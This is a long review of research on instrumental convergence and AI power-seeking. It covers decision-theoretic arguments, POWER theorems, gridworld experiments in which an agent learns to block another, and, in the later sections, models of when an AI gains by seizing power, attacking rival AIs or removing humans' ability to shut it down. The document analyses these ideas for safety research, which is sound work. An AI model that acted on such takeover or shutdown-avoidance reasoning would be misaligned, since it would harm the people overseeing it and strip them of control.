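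In his proof, an agent chooses between two kinds of power over four outcomes. One option lets it eliminate any one outcome, which leaves each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, which leaves each of the rest with 1/6. The table gives the expected utility of each option for two kinds of agent.

| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Boost one outcome |
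|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent eliminates to protect itself from the one outcome it dislikes, while the hard-to-please agent boosts to improve its chance of the one outcome it likes. If an agent in between values the best outcome at 1, the worst at 0, and the other two equally, it eliminates when that shared value is above 0.5 and boosts when it is below.

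The random process could meet all three conditions and still produce easy-to-please agents nearly all the time, in which case a random agent would almost certainly eliminate. If the process produced mostly hard-to-please agents, a random agent would almost certainly boost. A complete ranking has to put one option first or rank the two equally, so it will be wrong about at least one of these populations.

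Tarsney mentions one natural candidate for a complete measure, which is to take every possible set of outcomes, find the highest probability that the agent can give to each set, and average these probabilities. In this example both options score 31/48, or about 0.65, which suggests even odds. That would be correct if the utility of each outcome were an independent draw, spread evenly between 0 and 1. But the three conditions don't guarantee this, and real AIs might have quite different goals.

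### Near-absolute power and the multipolar case

Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that has it doesn't need to choose between eliminating bad outcomes and boosting good ones, because it can do both. In the four-outcome example, absolute power is worth 1 to either agent, which is the maximum possible value.

No real agent is likely to have absolute power, but Tarsney argues that near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Suppose an agent can give any of the four outcomes a probability of 97%, with 1% left for each of the others. This power is worth 0.97 to the hard-to-please agent, far more than either original option. It is worth 0.99 to the easy-to-please agent, which is better than boosting but slightly worse than eliminating. These results fit Tarsney's qualification that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless their prospects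 without it are already very good or the downsides of seeking it are very large.

The two agents would also accept different risks. Suppose each can already boost one outcome, and a failed bid for 97% control would leave it with its worst outcome, worth 0. The hard-to-please agent would make the bid if its chance of success were above about 52%, while the easy-to-please agent would need about 84%. This example leaves out other downsides of a takeover attempt, but the choice already depends heavily on what the agent can get without one.

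Tarsney argues that in a complex multipolar world like the present human one, even the most powerful members can't hope for anything close to absolute power. Seeking power also usually involves great risks and closes off some desirable options, such as a quiet private life. He concludes that instrumental convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting how AIs would behave in such a world.

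This conclusion is about prediction, and a less predictable AI isn't necessarily less power-seeking. Both agents in the example want power, but the observer can't tell which kind each will choose. If half of the AIs put most of their resources into defence and the other half into expansion, it would be hard to guess what any one of them would do, but the total effort spent on power would be enormous. An observer who knew more about their goals or the threats they faced might also predict their behaviour quite well.

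The argument also depends on near-absolute power being out of reach, and having many AIs doesn't guarantee that. If one of several equal AIs could win control through a new technology or an alliance, it would again be tempted to try. An AI might dislike power-seeking in itself, in which case no form of power would be absolutely convergent. But Tarsney points out that if we know nothing about an AI's goals, it is as likely to like power-seeking as to dislike it, so the weaker forms of convergence could still hold.

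### Gallow's even odds

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow begins with a similar question but reaches a more sceptical answer. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires. He treats an outcome as a complete history of the world, including Sia's own choices. Tea from the first voucher and tea from the second are therefore different outcomes, and Sia may care about the difference. So the possible outcomes of one option never include those of another.

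He assumes that every history has the same expected value to Sia, that its actual value is equally likely to be above or below that by any given amount, and that how much Sia values one history is independent of how much it values the others. He then proves that, for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. The result also covers complete plans, if Sia picks a plan at the start and keeps to it. Sia is therefore no more likely to prefer a plan that preserves its life over a given alternative than the reverse.

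Gallow does find three biases, including one towards choices that allow more choices later. The vouchers lead to three possible histories, two of which begin with the second voucher. If the values of all three histories come from the same distribution, Sia's favourite begins with the second voucher two times out of three. Tarsney's method gave three out of four, so the two philosophers are closer here than their conclusions suggest.

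A similar calculation favours keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can keep its present desires and later choose between two prizes, or accept new desires that will make it choose the first prize. Keeping its desires leaves two histories open, and changing them leaves only one, so the odds are again two to one in favour of keeping them.

The remaining bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an unpredictable act is an average over many histories, so it is rarely very high or very low. A more predictable act is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst of three or more options. In Gallow's example with three acts, the chances of being best are 38%, 33% and 29%, from the most predictable act to the least.

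Gallow denies that these biases amount to a drive for survival or power. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death and the same choice again if it survives. The bias towards later choices makes Sia more likely to play. He also doubts that Sia would be biased towards eliminating humanity. People's responses could make the outcome of such a plan hard to predict, and other agents tend to force more decisions on Sia, so a world without them might offer it fewer choices. The same considerations apply to an attack on rival AIs, though nobody has worked out which bias would be larger in a realistic conflict.

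He also objects to the inference that an agent is likely to pursue something because it would be useful. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and he might fail anyway. Having more options than other people can also be a disadvantage if it causes resentment and competition, though an AI on its own would not have that problem.

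### Replies to Gallow

Gallow warns that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then it is useful only in the trivial way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney answers that his definitions don't refer to the agent's particular ends. His results also imply that agents will sometimes take risks for power, which doesn't follow from the definitions alone.

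Jeremy Gillen makes a different objection in an exchange collected in *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*. Even if each complete plan has only an even chance of beating any other, nearly all of the best plans could still begin with gaining power, for instance by improving technology.

In a simplified version of his example, an AI has ten moves to set a dial as close as possible to a target, which could be anywhere from −1 to 1. Each ordinary move shifts the dial by up to 0.01, so ten of them can take it from 0 to anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. If the AI spends its first move on better technology, each of the other nine can shift the dial by up to 0.1, so it can reach anywhere between −0.9 and 0.9. The technology gets the dial closer to 90% of targets and makes no difference for the rest.

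This example assumes that an AI that wants the dial at 0.7 would be almost as happy with 0.69. On Gallow's assumptions, how much Sia likes one history is independent of how much it likes a very similar one. If each first move let Sia bring about the same number of histories with certainty, and Sia's values for them were all independent and set in the same way, then improving technology would be no likelier than any other move to begin the best plan. The dispute depends on whether agents value similar worlds similarly. Commenters on *Instrumental Convergence?*, the draft that Gallow posted online, argued that they would. This seems right for most recognisable goals, which favours Gillen. An AI that wants a million paperclips, for example, would presumably be fairly content with 999,999.

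Another commenter on *Instrumental Convergence?* argued that "most goals" is an arbitrary notion, and that the only meaningful distribution of goals is the one that real training methods produce. The objection applies to Tarsney's random agents as much as to Sia. Gallow replied to critics of his distribution that he had chosen the most natural one he could find, and asked which distribution they thought would make power-seeking likely. That is a fair question, but answering it would require evidence about trained AIs.

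### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Like Gallow, Thorstad doubts that agents will pursue power just because it is useful, but much of his criticism concerns formal theorems about power-seeking. His 2026 paper is almost certainly a revision of *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Both papers state the central argument in nearly the same words, and the 2026 paper mentions a longer version containing a criticism that appears in the 2024 paper. The 2026 paper reduces five general challenges to three and adds a discussion of badly chosen goals.

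The criticism that Thorstad later cut concerns a model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in which an AI allocates resources among regions of the universe. The AI will strip a region it doesn't care about if it gets back at least as much as it uses there, and a region it does care about if the gain elsewhere is large enough. Thorstad replies that this depends on how much weight the AI gives to the region where humans live. If its designers made that weight large, the AI would move resources into the region instead. The model also includes nobody who could defend a region. If a rival could make the AI use more resources to strip a region than it gained, the AI would have no incentive to do so, even if it cared nothing about the people there.

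Thorstad mainly criticizes a theorem by Turner and colleagues, who measure an agent's power by how well it could expect to do across many possible goals. They consider all the ways of reassigning an agent's rewards among the situations it could reach. Under most of these reassignments, the agent does better by keeping its options open, and so by avoiding being switched off. Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity.

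He also describes a modified problem in which the agent can enter Dreamland instead of being switched off. Dreamland is a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the agent can never return. If Dreamland is big enough, then under most reassignments of reward the agent will do best by going there, so this simple fix seems to remove the danger. We could object that a clever agent would see that all these states are much alike, but then we can no longer infer much from the number of available states about whether the agent would accept shutdown either.

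His last challenge is that we can learn little about which goals an agent will actually have by counting possible goals. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. The same challenge applies to Tarsney's definitions that use relabelling. It is weaker against plain inclusion and interiority, which don't depend on swapping one outcome for another.

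Tarsney partly replies to the 2024 version. He accepts that existing theorems rest on narrow assumptions and offers a more general argument that power is convergent. But he doesn't claim that real AIs will have random goals, or that they will seek enough power to cause a catastrophe, so Thorstad's strongest objection remains. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to their critics, still take instrumental convergence to suggest that AIs will seek power and self-preservation, an inference that Gallow and Thorstad question.

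Thorstad's case for optimism also has a weakness. He argues that language models understand morality too well to pursue a badly stated goal regardless of the harm. As an example, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. The answer shows that the model could recognise the right response, but not how an AI would act if it had the power to carry out such a plan. Tarsney adds that the case for concern doesn't require near-certainty, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

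## Does one agent's gain in power cost the others theirs?

Sometimes an AI can gain power only by taking it from someone else, as when two AIs want the same data centre. At other times everyone can gain at once, for instance by sharing a discovery. Tarsney's decision trees can't distinguish these cases because they include no other players. Some researchers have tried to distinguish them with a measure called POWER, which is the value an agent can expect from a position, averaged over many possible goals.

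### POWER for a single agent

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define POWER for an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each one. A reward function, which gives every state a number, represents the agent's goal. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent values the next step relative to the present one. The POWER of a state s is then

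POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in s, V(s) is the largest discounted total reward the agent could collect starting from s, and E is the average over the possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The fraction in front converts the remaining total into an average reward per step, so that patient and impatient agents can be compared.

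Suppose the reward of each state is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, independently of the others. An agent stuck in one state forever can expect 1/2 per step, so its POWER is 1/2. If it can also move to a second state and stay there, it gets the better of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. With nine such states to choose from, its POWER is 9/10, and a tenth would raise this only to 10/11. POWER also depends on whether the agent can stay in the state it prefers. If it must return to the first state immediately after each visit to the second, even a very patient agent has a POWER of only about 0.58, because it can be in the second state at most every other step.

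Tarsney calls the work on POWER the closest precedent for his own account of power. His definitions leave many pairs of options unranked, whereas POWER gives every state a number, but only after someone has chosen a distribution of goals. For example, if the distribution contains only the goal of being switched off, the switched-off state has the highest POWER.

To depend less on that choice, Turner and colleagues compare results across the reassignments of reward that Thorstad discusses. Suppose one state offers copies of all of another state's options, plus some extra ones. Whenever a reward function favours the state with fewer options, swapping the rewards of matching states produces one that favours the state with more. At least as many reassignments therefore favour the state with more options as favour the other. Their theorem about keeping options open rests on similar arguments and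 requires an environment with the right symmetries. The part about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their long-run average reward. They also describe one environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

None of these theorems includes a second agent. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else, but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when or why POWER-seeking disempowers others.

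### POWER among several players

In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos and Turner (2021) measure an agent's power by holding the other players' strategies fixed, whatever they are, and asking how well the agent could do in response. Turner's first idea was to ask what an agent could achieve if everyone else did their best to stop it. That was not quite right, because most agents simply pursue their own goals and aim neither to help nor to hinder others.

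In their model, chance gives each player a goal from a distribution that everyone knows. The players then choose their actions at the same time, and each player's payoff depends on its own goal and on what everyone does. A strategy specifies what a player will do for each goal it might have, possibly at random. The POWER of player i is

POWER(i) = E[highest expected payoff that i could get from any of its actions, given the others' strategies]

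where E is now the average over i's possible goals. The player's own strategy doesn't appear in the formula. A player that makes terrible choices can still have a lot of POWER, as long as a good choice is open to it.

Stavrianos and Turner prove that in a constant-sum game, where the payoffs always total c, the players' total POWER is at least c. It equals c only if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

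Whatever a player's goal, its best action must earn at least as much as its actual strategy, because a maximum can't be lower than an average. The player's POWER is therefore at least its expected payoff, and total POWER is at least the total expected payoff, which is c. The two totals are equal only if every player's strategy is already a best response to the others, as in a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, total POWER exceeds c by the sum of what each player could gain by changing its strategy while the others kept theirs.

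In matching pennies, a simple example, two AIs each show heads or tails. The Matcher gets 1 if the coins match, the Evader gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0, so c is 1. Each AI has only one possible goal, so there is no need to average.

| Strategies | Matcher's POWER | Evader's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Matcher shows heads 70% of the time, Evader 50% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
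| Both show heads 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If both predictably show heads, the Matcher wins every round, so its POWER is 1. The Evader's POWER is also 1, because it could win every round by switching to tails. In the middle row, the Evader could win 70% of the time by always showing tails. In the last row, neither AI can exploit the other, and total POWER is at its minimum.

Stavrianos and Turner see the same thing in a chess game between two beginners. Either could win easily by playing perfectly against the other's clumsy moves, so both have a lot of POWER, although only one can win. As players improve, they leave fewer mistakes for others to exploit, which is why Stavrianos and Turner expect POWER to become scarcer as agents become more capable.

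In the comments on their post, Daniel Kokotajlo found it odd that the players' collective POWER increases as everyone plays worse, since bad play in a constant-sum game doesn't make the group better off. He suggested a separate notion of "useful power", equal to a player's share of the total. Turner replied that our intuitions are probably wrong here, because players lose real opportunities when others stop making mistakes they could exploit. Both points seem mathematically right to me, but they concern different things.

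Total POWER adds up opportunities that the players could not all take at once, so it measures how exploitable the players are rather than how much they could achieve together.

The theorem is also consistent with improvements that increase total POWER. Suppose the Evader always shows heads while the Matcher chooses at random. The Matcher's POWER is 1 and the Evader's is 0.5, for a total of 1.5. If the Matcher improves by always showing heads, it wins every round but becomes predictable, so the Evader's POWER rises to 1 and the total to 2. Total POWER is lowest when all agents play well against each other, and an AI that specialises in beating one weak opponent may become exploitable.

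At equilibrium, though, total POWER is fixed at c, so if a change in circumstances leads to a new equilibrium with the same c, the other AIs together must lose whatever one AI gains. Another commenter thought this too obvious to need a theorem. Turner answered that it hadn't been obvious beforehand, and admitted to having wrongly expected total POWER to be constant even away from equilibrium.

Turner has since become much more critical of the assumptions behind this research. Turner's own copy of the 2021 post carries a warning that treating reward functions as goals is a misconception, since in training a reward mostly determines how strongly the system's parameters change. In 2023, Turner added a similar note to *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, an earlier post about single agents, describing it as "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically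 irrelevant to alignment". This objection is a serious problem for predicting what a trained AI will do by counting reward functions, but it matters less for the constant-sum theorem, which applies to any players with payoffs, regardless of where those payoffs came from.

### When the payoffs don't add up to a constant

Few real conflicts are constant-sum, even when resources are fixed. *zero sum is a misnomer* points out that payoffs in game theory have to be utilities, not money or property, and that a transfer that leaves total property unchanged can easily change total utility.

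For example, suppose two AIs dispute six processors. Having all six is worth 1 to either AI, having three is worth 0.8, and having none is worth 0. If they fight and each has an even chance of taking all six, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. An even split gives each 0.8. The number of processors is the same in both cases, but the total payoff is 1.6 with a split and 1 with a fight, so the theorem doesn't apply and both AIs would gain from a deal.

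The data centre shared by the chess AI and the pi AI isn't constant-sum either. If the pi AI grabs, the chess AI can get at most 1, by grabbing too, so its POWER is 1. If the pi AI holds back, the chess AI could get 5 by grabbing, so its POWER is 5. The same holds for the pi AI. Total POWER is therefore 2 when both grab and 10 when both hold back, although the two AIs can never collect more than 6 between them.

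Holding back isn't an equilibrium in that game, but it would be if an authority fined grabbers 2.5. Each AI's POWER would then be 3, compared with 1 in the equilibrium without the authority. Losing the option to grab without a fine would therefore give both AIs more POWER.

If the players have identical payoffs, Stavrianos and Turner suspect that each can have as much POWER as it would in its best case. This seems to require coordination as well as shared goals. Suppose two AIs each get 1 if they choose the same file format and 0 if they don't. If both predictably choose the first format, each has a POWER of 1. Predictability helps both AIs here, although it would let an opponent win at matching pennies. If both choose at random, each has a POWER of only 0.5, and neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. Both situations are equilibria, but moving from the second to the first would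 double each AI's POWER.

Most relationships between AIs would presumably fall between these extremes. When a commenter asked whether POWER is scarce in games that aren't constant-sum, Stavrianos said that this was still a conjecture. The file-format example shows that one player's gain doesn't always reduce another's POWER, but POWER could still tend to be scarce when players have different goals.

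### Harris and Suo's gridworlds

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo looked for such a tendency by computing POWER for two simulated agents that move around a small grid. They call one agent the human and the other the AI. A policy is a rule that tells an agent what to do in every state, and a state here is a pair of positions, one for each agent. The procedure has a fixed order:

1. They draw a reward function for each agent.
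2. The human learns its best policy while the AI moves at random, as if nobody had built the AI yet.
3. They freeze the human's policy, and the AI learns its best policy against it.
4. They calculate how much reward each agent can expect from every pair of positions, and average the results over many draws.

The human's POWER in these experiments is therefore how well its old policy performs in a world that now contains a capable AI, rather than the best it could achieve, as on Stavrianos and Turner's definition. Harris and Suo adopted this order partly because a game may have several equilibria. If both agents kept adapting, the value of a position could depend on which equilibrium they reached, and POWER would no longer be a single number.

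The smallest grid is three cells by three, and the two agents can share a cell, so there are 81 joint states. When both agents had exactly the same reward function, they had equal POWER in every state, so the correlation between their POWERs was 1. The human's POWER was about 0.921 when the AI stood in the centre and the human in a corner, and 0.914 when they changed places, so the human benefited more from the AI's freedom of movement than from its own.

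Harris and Suo then gave the agents independent reward functions, so one agent's goal revealed nothing about the other's. The correlation between their POWERs fell to about −0.5. The human now did best when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner with few moves available. Although the agents' final goals were unrelated, positions useful to one tended to be bad for the other, which Harris and Suo call "instrumental misalignment by default".

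They also tested how similar the goals had to be to remove the conflict. In each draw, the agents received identical reward functions with some probability and independent ones otherwise. The correlation between their POWERs reached zero when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2, so the goals had to overlap somewhat just to reach neutrality. Another way of mixing the goals could give a different threshold.

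Even though the agents' goals were independent, each agent's position affected the other's rewards, because Harris and Suo drew a separate reward for every pair of positions. The human might get a high reward for standing in the centre while the AI is in the top left corner, but a low one if the AI steps right. Every move by the AI therefore changes the rewards that the human can reach. If each agent's rewards had depended only on its own position, neither could have affected the other on this grid, and the correlation across the 81 states would have been exactly zero.

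The result therefore shows only that agents with unrelated goals can clash when each cares about things the other can change. Real AIs that share land, energy and computers would often be in that situation, but probably to a lesser extent than agents whose every reward depends on where the other is.

### Blocking the corridor

In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (2022), Harris and Suo moved the agents to a maze with 31 open cells and kept their goals independent. They compared short-sighted agents (discount factor 0.1) with far-sighted ones (0.99). A reward two steps away counts for a hundredth of an immediate one to the short-sighted agents, while a reward ten steps away still counts for about 90% of an immediate one to the far-sighted agents.

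They ran each version twice. In one run the agents could occupy the same cell, which gives 961 joint states. In the other they couldn't, which leaves 930 and lets one agent block the other. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWERs.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-sighted (0.1)** | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| **Far-sighted (0.99)** | −0.32 | −0.45 |

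The ban on sharing cells made the short-sighted agents' interests less opposed. Under the ban, two agents next to each other in a corridor restricted each other's next move, so both had less POWER there and a reason to keep their distance. Without the ban, the human's POWER in one position was 0.680 with the AI in the adjacent corridor cell and 0.653 with the AI at a junction further away. With the ban, these figures were 0.640 and 0.651, so the human was slightly better off with the AI at the junction, even though the AI had more freedom there.

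For the far-sighted agents, the same ban made things worse. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in the dead-end corridor in the maze's upper right corner and the AI was close enough to block the exit. The human's POWER in those positions was much lower. Nobody had given the AI a goal of trapping the human. Blocking was presumably so useful because a trapped human can no longer disturb the arrangement of positions that the AI wants.

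Harris and Suo noticed that signs of blocking appeared quite suddenly as they raised the discount factor above about 0.9. Tests on less patient agents alone would have given little warning. But they report this as an anecdote, and describe their results overall as existence proofs based on a few examples. A different maze, or rewards concentrated in a few states, might give different results.

### Dominance is not rivalry

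The most important limit on these experiments is that the AI learns against a human who can't respond. The human never discovers that the corridor is dangerous, and the AI can predict the human's every move. This explains why the AI's POWER often hardly depended on where the human was. Harris and Suo chose this set-up because they expect powerful AIs to learn so much faster than people that humans will seem to stand still. When a reader asked how their measure would work for two chess players of similar strength, the reply was that the measure would be of little use there.

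The experiments therefore model what happens to the weaker party when one agent dominates. Two equally capable AIs, by contrast, would each adapt to the other. A far-sighted AI that expected its rival to block the corridor could avoid the corridor or move to block the rival first. Such responses might make the conflict milder or more intense, and we can't tell which from the correlations in the maze.

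More recent experiments suggest that an AI can reduce someone's power without competing with them. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put three agents on a grid: a user, an assistant that helps the user, and a bystander. The user and the bystander walk to their own targets, and the assistant moves boxes that may block either of them. The researchers measured empowerment instead of POWER. Empowerment is how much information an agent's actions carry about the states that follow, so an agent has none if the same thing happens whatever it does.

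In one study, researchers trained assistants to increase a user's empowerment and compared a bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that moves at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities. The assistants' objectives did not include harming the bystander or protecting its interests.

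Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which such a loss must occur. Roughly, the harm from moves that help the user at the bystander's expense must outweigh any benefit to the bystander from the assistant's other moves. If an assistant makes ten more harmful moves than the reference assistant, each causing the bystander a loss of at least 0.2, and its other moves benefit the bystander by at most 1 in total, the bystander ends up at least 1 worse off.

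The rate of such losses varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even on the same grid layouts, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. A more capable assistant may find a way to clear the user's path without blocking anyone else's. But the bystander follows a fixed policy here too, so it never learns to avoid the assistant or to get one of its own.

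## When does an AI do better by seizing power than by cooperating?

An AI that could gain power at other agents' expense may still decide not to try, because it could fail and lose what it already has. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) applies this point to Omohundro's argument that almost any advanced AI will want to survive and gather resources. An AI that is certain to defeat humanity risks nothing by attacking. An AI that might win, but can't be confident of it, is less likely to succeed and also has less reason to attack instead of cooperating. The risk of takeover therefore falls faster than the AI's chance of success. For example, an AI with a 5% chance of taking over if it tried poses less than a 5% risk of takeover, if it might decide those odds are too low to try.

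Shulman wrote about conflict between AIs and humanity, but the same reasoning applies when some of an AI's opponents are other AIs.

### The takeover threshold

Let s be the value an AI places on a successful takeover, f the value it places on a failed attempt, and c the value it places on cooperating. These are the three quantities that Shulman considers decisive. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected value is ps + (1 − p)f. As long as the AI prefers success to failure, this is more than c when

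p > (c − f) / (s − f)

The numerator is the value of cooperating minus the value of failing, and the denominator is the value of winning minus the value of failing. The value of cooperating includes future trade that an attack would put at risk, so repeated dealings can raise the threshold.

Suppose ten equally strong AIs each control a tenth of the world's resources. A successful attacker gets everything and a failed one gets nothing. If an AI's value is linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much, then c is 0.1, s is 1 and f is 0. The AI should attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 10%.

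Many goals have diminishing returns. If value is the square root of resources, a tenth of the resources is worth about 32% as much as all of them, so the chance of success needed to justify an attack rises from 10% to about 32%. An AI with a 20% chance would therefore attack if its returns were linear but cooperate if they diminished this way.

The threshold depends heavily on how bad failure is. If the other nine AIs can't fully punish a failed attacker, and it keeps 8% of all resources, the threshold in the linear case is only about 2%. If they instead use its computers for a purpose it hates, an outcome it values at −0.5, the threshold is 40%. Damage from the fighting also raises the threshold. If the winner inherits only half of the original resources, the linear threshold doubles to 20%.

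### Why more rivals don't guarantee restraint

Having more rivals lowers an AI's chance of defeating them all, but it also shrinks the share that each AI can expect from cooperating, so an AI with many rivals may still do better by seizing power. The table assumes that cooperating AIs divide everything equally and, as before, that an AI that tries to seize power and fails gets nothing.

| Number of equal AIs | Share from cooperating | Threshold if value is linear | Threshold if value is the square root |
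|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 32% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 18% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 10% |

If every AI fights for itself and all are equally likely to win, adding rivals reduces an AI's chance of winning as fast as it reduces the share it would get by cooperating. An AI with linear value is then indifferent between fighting and cooperating, however many rivals it has, while an AI with diminishing returns always prefers to cooperate. If the others unite against whoever attacks first, the attacker's chance of winning falls faster than the share, and even an AI with linear value prefers to cooperate.

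However, adding rivals might hardly reduce an AI's chance of success. Suppose an AI discovers a flaw in software that all its rivals use, which gives it a 20% chance of disabling them all at once. Extra rivals don't lower that chance, but they reduce what the AI would gain by cooperating, so it has less to lose by attacking. With one rival, it would cooperate whether the value it places on resources is linear or proportional to their square root. With nine rivals, it would attack if the value is linear. With 29, it would attack even if the value is proportional to the square root.

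A larger population of AIs also contains more potential attackers. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warns that an AI might try to take over because it overestimates its chance of success, and that overconfidence seems plausibly common in current AIs. If each of ten AIs has an independent 5% chance of attacking because of this mistake, the chance that at least one attacks is about 40%.

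### When somebody else might strike first

An AI that cooperates might still lose its share if another AI takes over, a risk ignored so far. *Defect or Cooperate*, a 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, includes this risk. In its example, an AI that wants to make paperclips controls a tenth of the available computers and has nine rivals, including one that wants toothbrushes and one that wants to be nice to humanity. F is the AI's chance of success if it tries to grab everything. G is the chance that no other AI succeeds in such a grab if it cooperates. The AI can expect F of the total by attacking and G/10 by cooperating, so it should attack if F exceeds G/10.

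The post assumes that the AIs are roughly equal in power, so the group is equally likely to stop any defector. It works through three cases:

| Chance that the others stop a defector | Expected share from attacking (F) | Expected share from cooperating (G/10) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.099 | Cooperate |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | Attack, by a small margin |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.05 | Attack |

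Seizing power and cooperating are equally good for an AI when the other AIs stop a defector about 91% of the time. Peace among these AIs therefore needs very reliable enforcement, and one commenter doubted that anyone yet knew how to detect and destroy a rogue AI.

The values of G in the table are right if exactly one rival makes an attempt, but there are nine who might. If all nine eventually try, each with a 10% chance of success, the probability that they all fail is only about 39%. Cooperating is then worth 0.039, far less than the 0.10 from attacking first. If none of them ever tries, cooperating is also worth 0.10, and the AI is indifferent between cooperating and attacking first.

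Whether an AI attacks can therefore depend on what it expects the others to do. Suppose the group stops 92% of attempts. For an AI that expects peace, attacking is worth 0.08 and cooperating is worth 0.10, so it cooperates. If it expects all nine rivals to make an attempt, cooperating is worth only about 0.047, so it attacks first. The same ten AIs could therefore keep the peace or scramble for control. This second outcome depends on the assumption that a failed attacker's computers are lost in the fighting. If the survivors divided them instead, an AI would have more reason to wait for the others to attack and fail.

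*Defect or Cooperate* also points out that its payoffs are pessimistic, because they assume nothing useful to one AI is useful to another. If shared projects made cooperation worth 30% of the total to each AI instead of 10%, the AI in the 90% case would expect 0.27 from cooperating and 0.10 from seizing power, so it would cooperate. The AIs might also cooperate only until they can leave for different stars. By the post's estimate, turning the Earth's crust into paperclips would yield at most 10^20 paperclip-years (one paperclip existing for one year), while the galaxy would yield about 10^40. A paperclip maximiser that can leave safely therefore has little reason to risk its future by fighting over Earth.

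If an AI doubts that the peace will last, it may attack even with very poor odds. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) describes two AIs that could each gain a decisive strategic advantage if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to act first. For example, an AI might have a 5% chance of success today and a 40% chance after another year of preparation, but face a 95% chance that its rival takes over before then. Waiting would give it only a 2% chance of success (5% of 40%). A promise of half of everything would be worth only 2.5% of everything in expectation, because the rival will probably win before the AI can collect. The AI's best option is therefore to attack today, even though it has only a 5% chance of success.

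In Sotala's scenario "the wars of the desperate AIs", many AIs attack despite knowing that they will probably fail. Humanity contains them all, but only after some have done catastrophic damage. Sotala calls the ability to cause damage on that scale, ten million deaths or more, a major strategic advantage. An AI therefore isn't safe just because its attempt to take over would probably fail.

An AI may also face the risk that people will shut it down. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns the same reward r in every time step until humans shut it down, which happens with a fixed probability q in each step. At any point, the AI can permanently remove their control at a one-time loss of C. With a discount factor of γ, taking control immediately is worth γr/(1 − γ) − C, and never doing so is worth r/(1 − γ(1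 − q)).

If r is 1, γ is 0.99 and q is 1%, remaining under human control is worth about 50 and taking control is worth 99 minus the cost. The AI therefore takes control if the cost is less than about 49. A short-sighted AI with a discount factor of 0.5 would never take control, because it cares too little about the future rewards it would protect by doing so.

In this model a takeover always succeeds, which is unrealistic for an AI with capable opponents. If a failed attempt instead left the AI with nothing, an attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 51%, even if it had no other downside. Reducing the risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per step would raise this threshold to 92%, because staying under control would be much less dangerous for the AI. Threats can therefore provoke the attack they are meant to prevent. But the AI in this model gains only safety from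 taking over. An AI that also wanted everyone else's resources would have a reason to attack even if nobody threatened it.

Saklakov also proves that if the AI loses nothing by attempting a takeover, no stable peace is possible, because a rational human authority will foresee the attempt and act first. The proof assumes that each side knows the other's incentives. It covers one AI and one human authority, and leaves the case of several AIs open. Two AIs could plausibly face the same problem, since each might foresee an attempt by the other and act first.

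### Carlsmith's conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyses an AI's incentives in more detail in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He begins with two other requirements. The AI has to make plans, consider seizing power among them, and act on the plan it chooses. It also has to care about outcomes far enough ahead that it has time to gain power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from more computing power, but it may not have time to get it by hacking.

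If an AI meets both requirements, what it does depends on its chance of success and on four attitudes:

- Satisfaction is how much the AI likes its best option that doesn't involve seizing power.
- Ambition is how much it values the power it would win.
- Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way.
- Failure aversion is how much it dislikes the outcomes in which it tries and fails.

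In the formula, satisfaction corresponds to c, failure aversion corresponds to f, and ambition and inhibition together determine s. Inhibition can also make failure worse, since an AI that tries to seize power and fails may have done most of the same things as one that succeeds.

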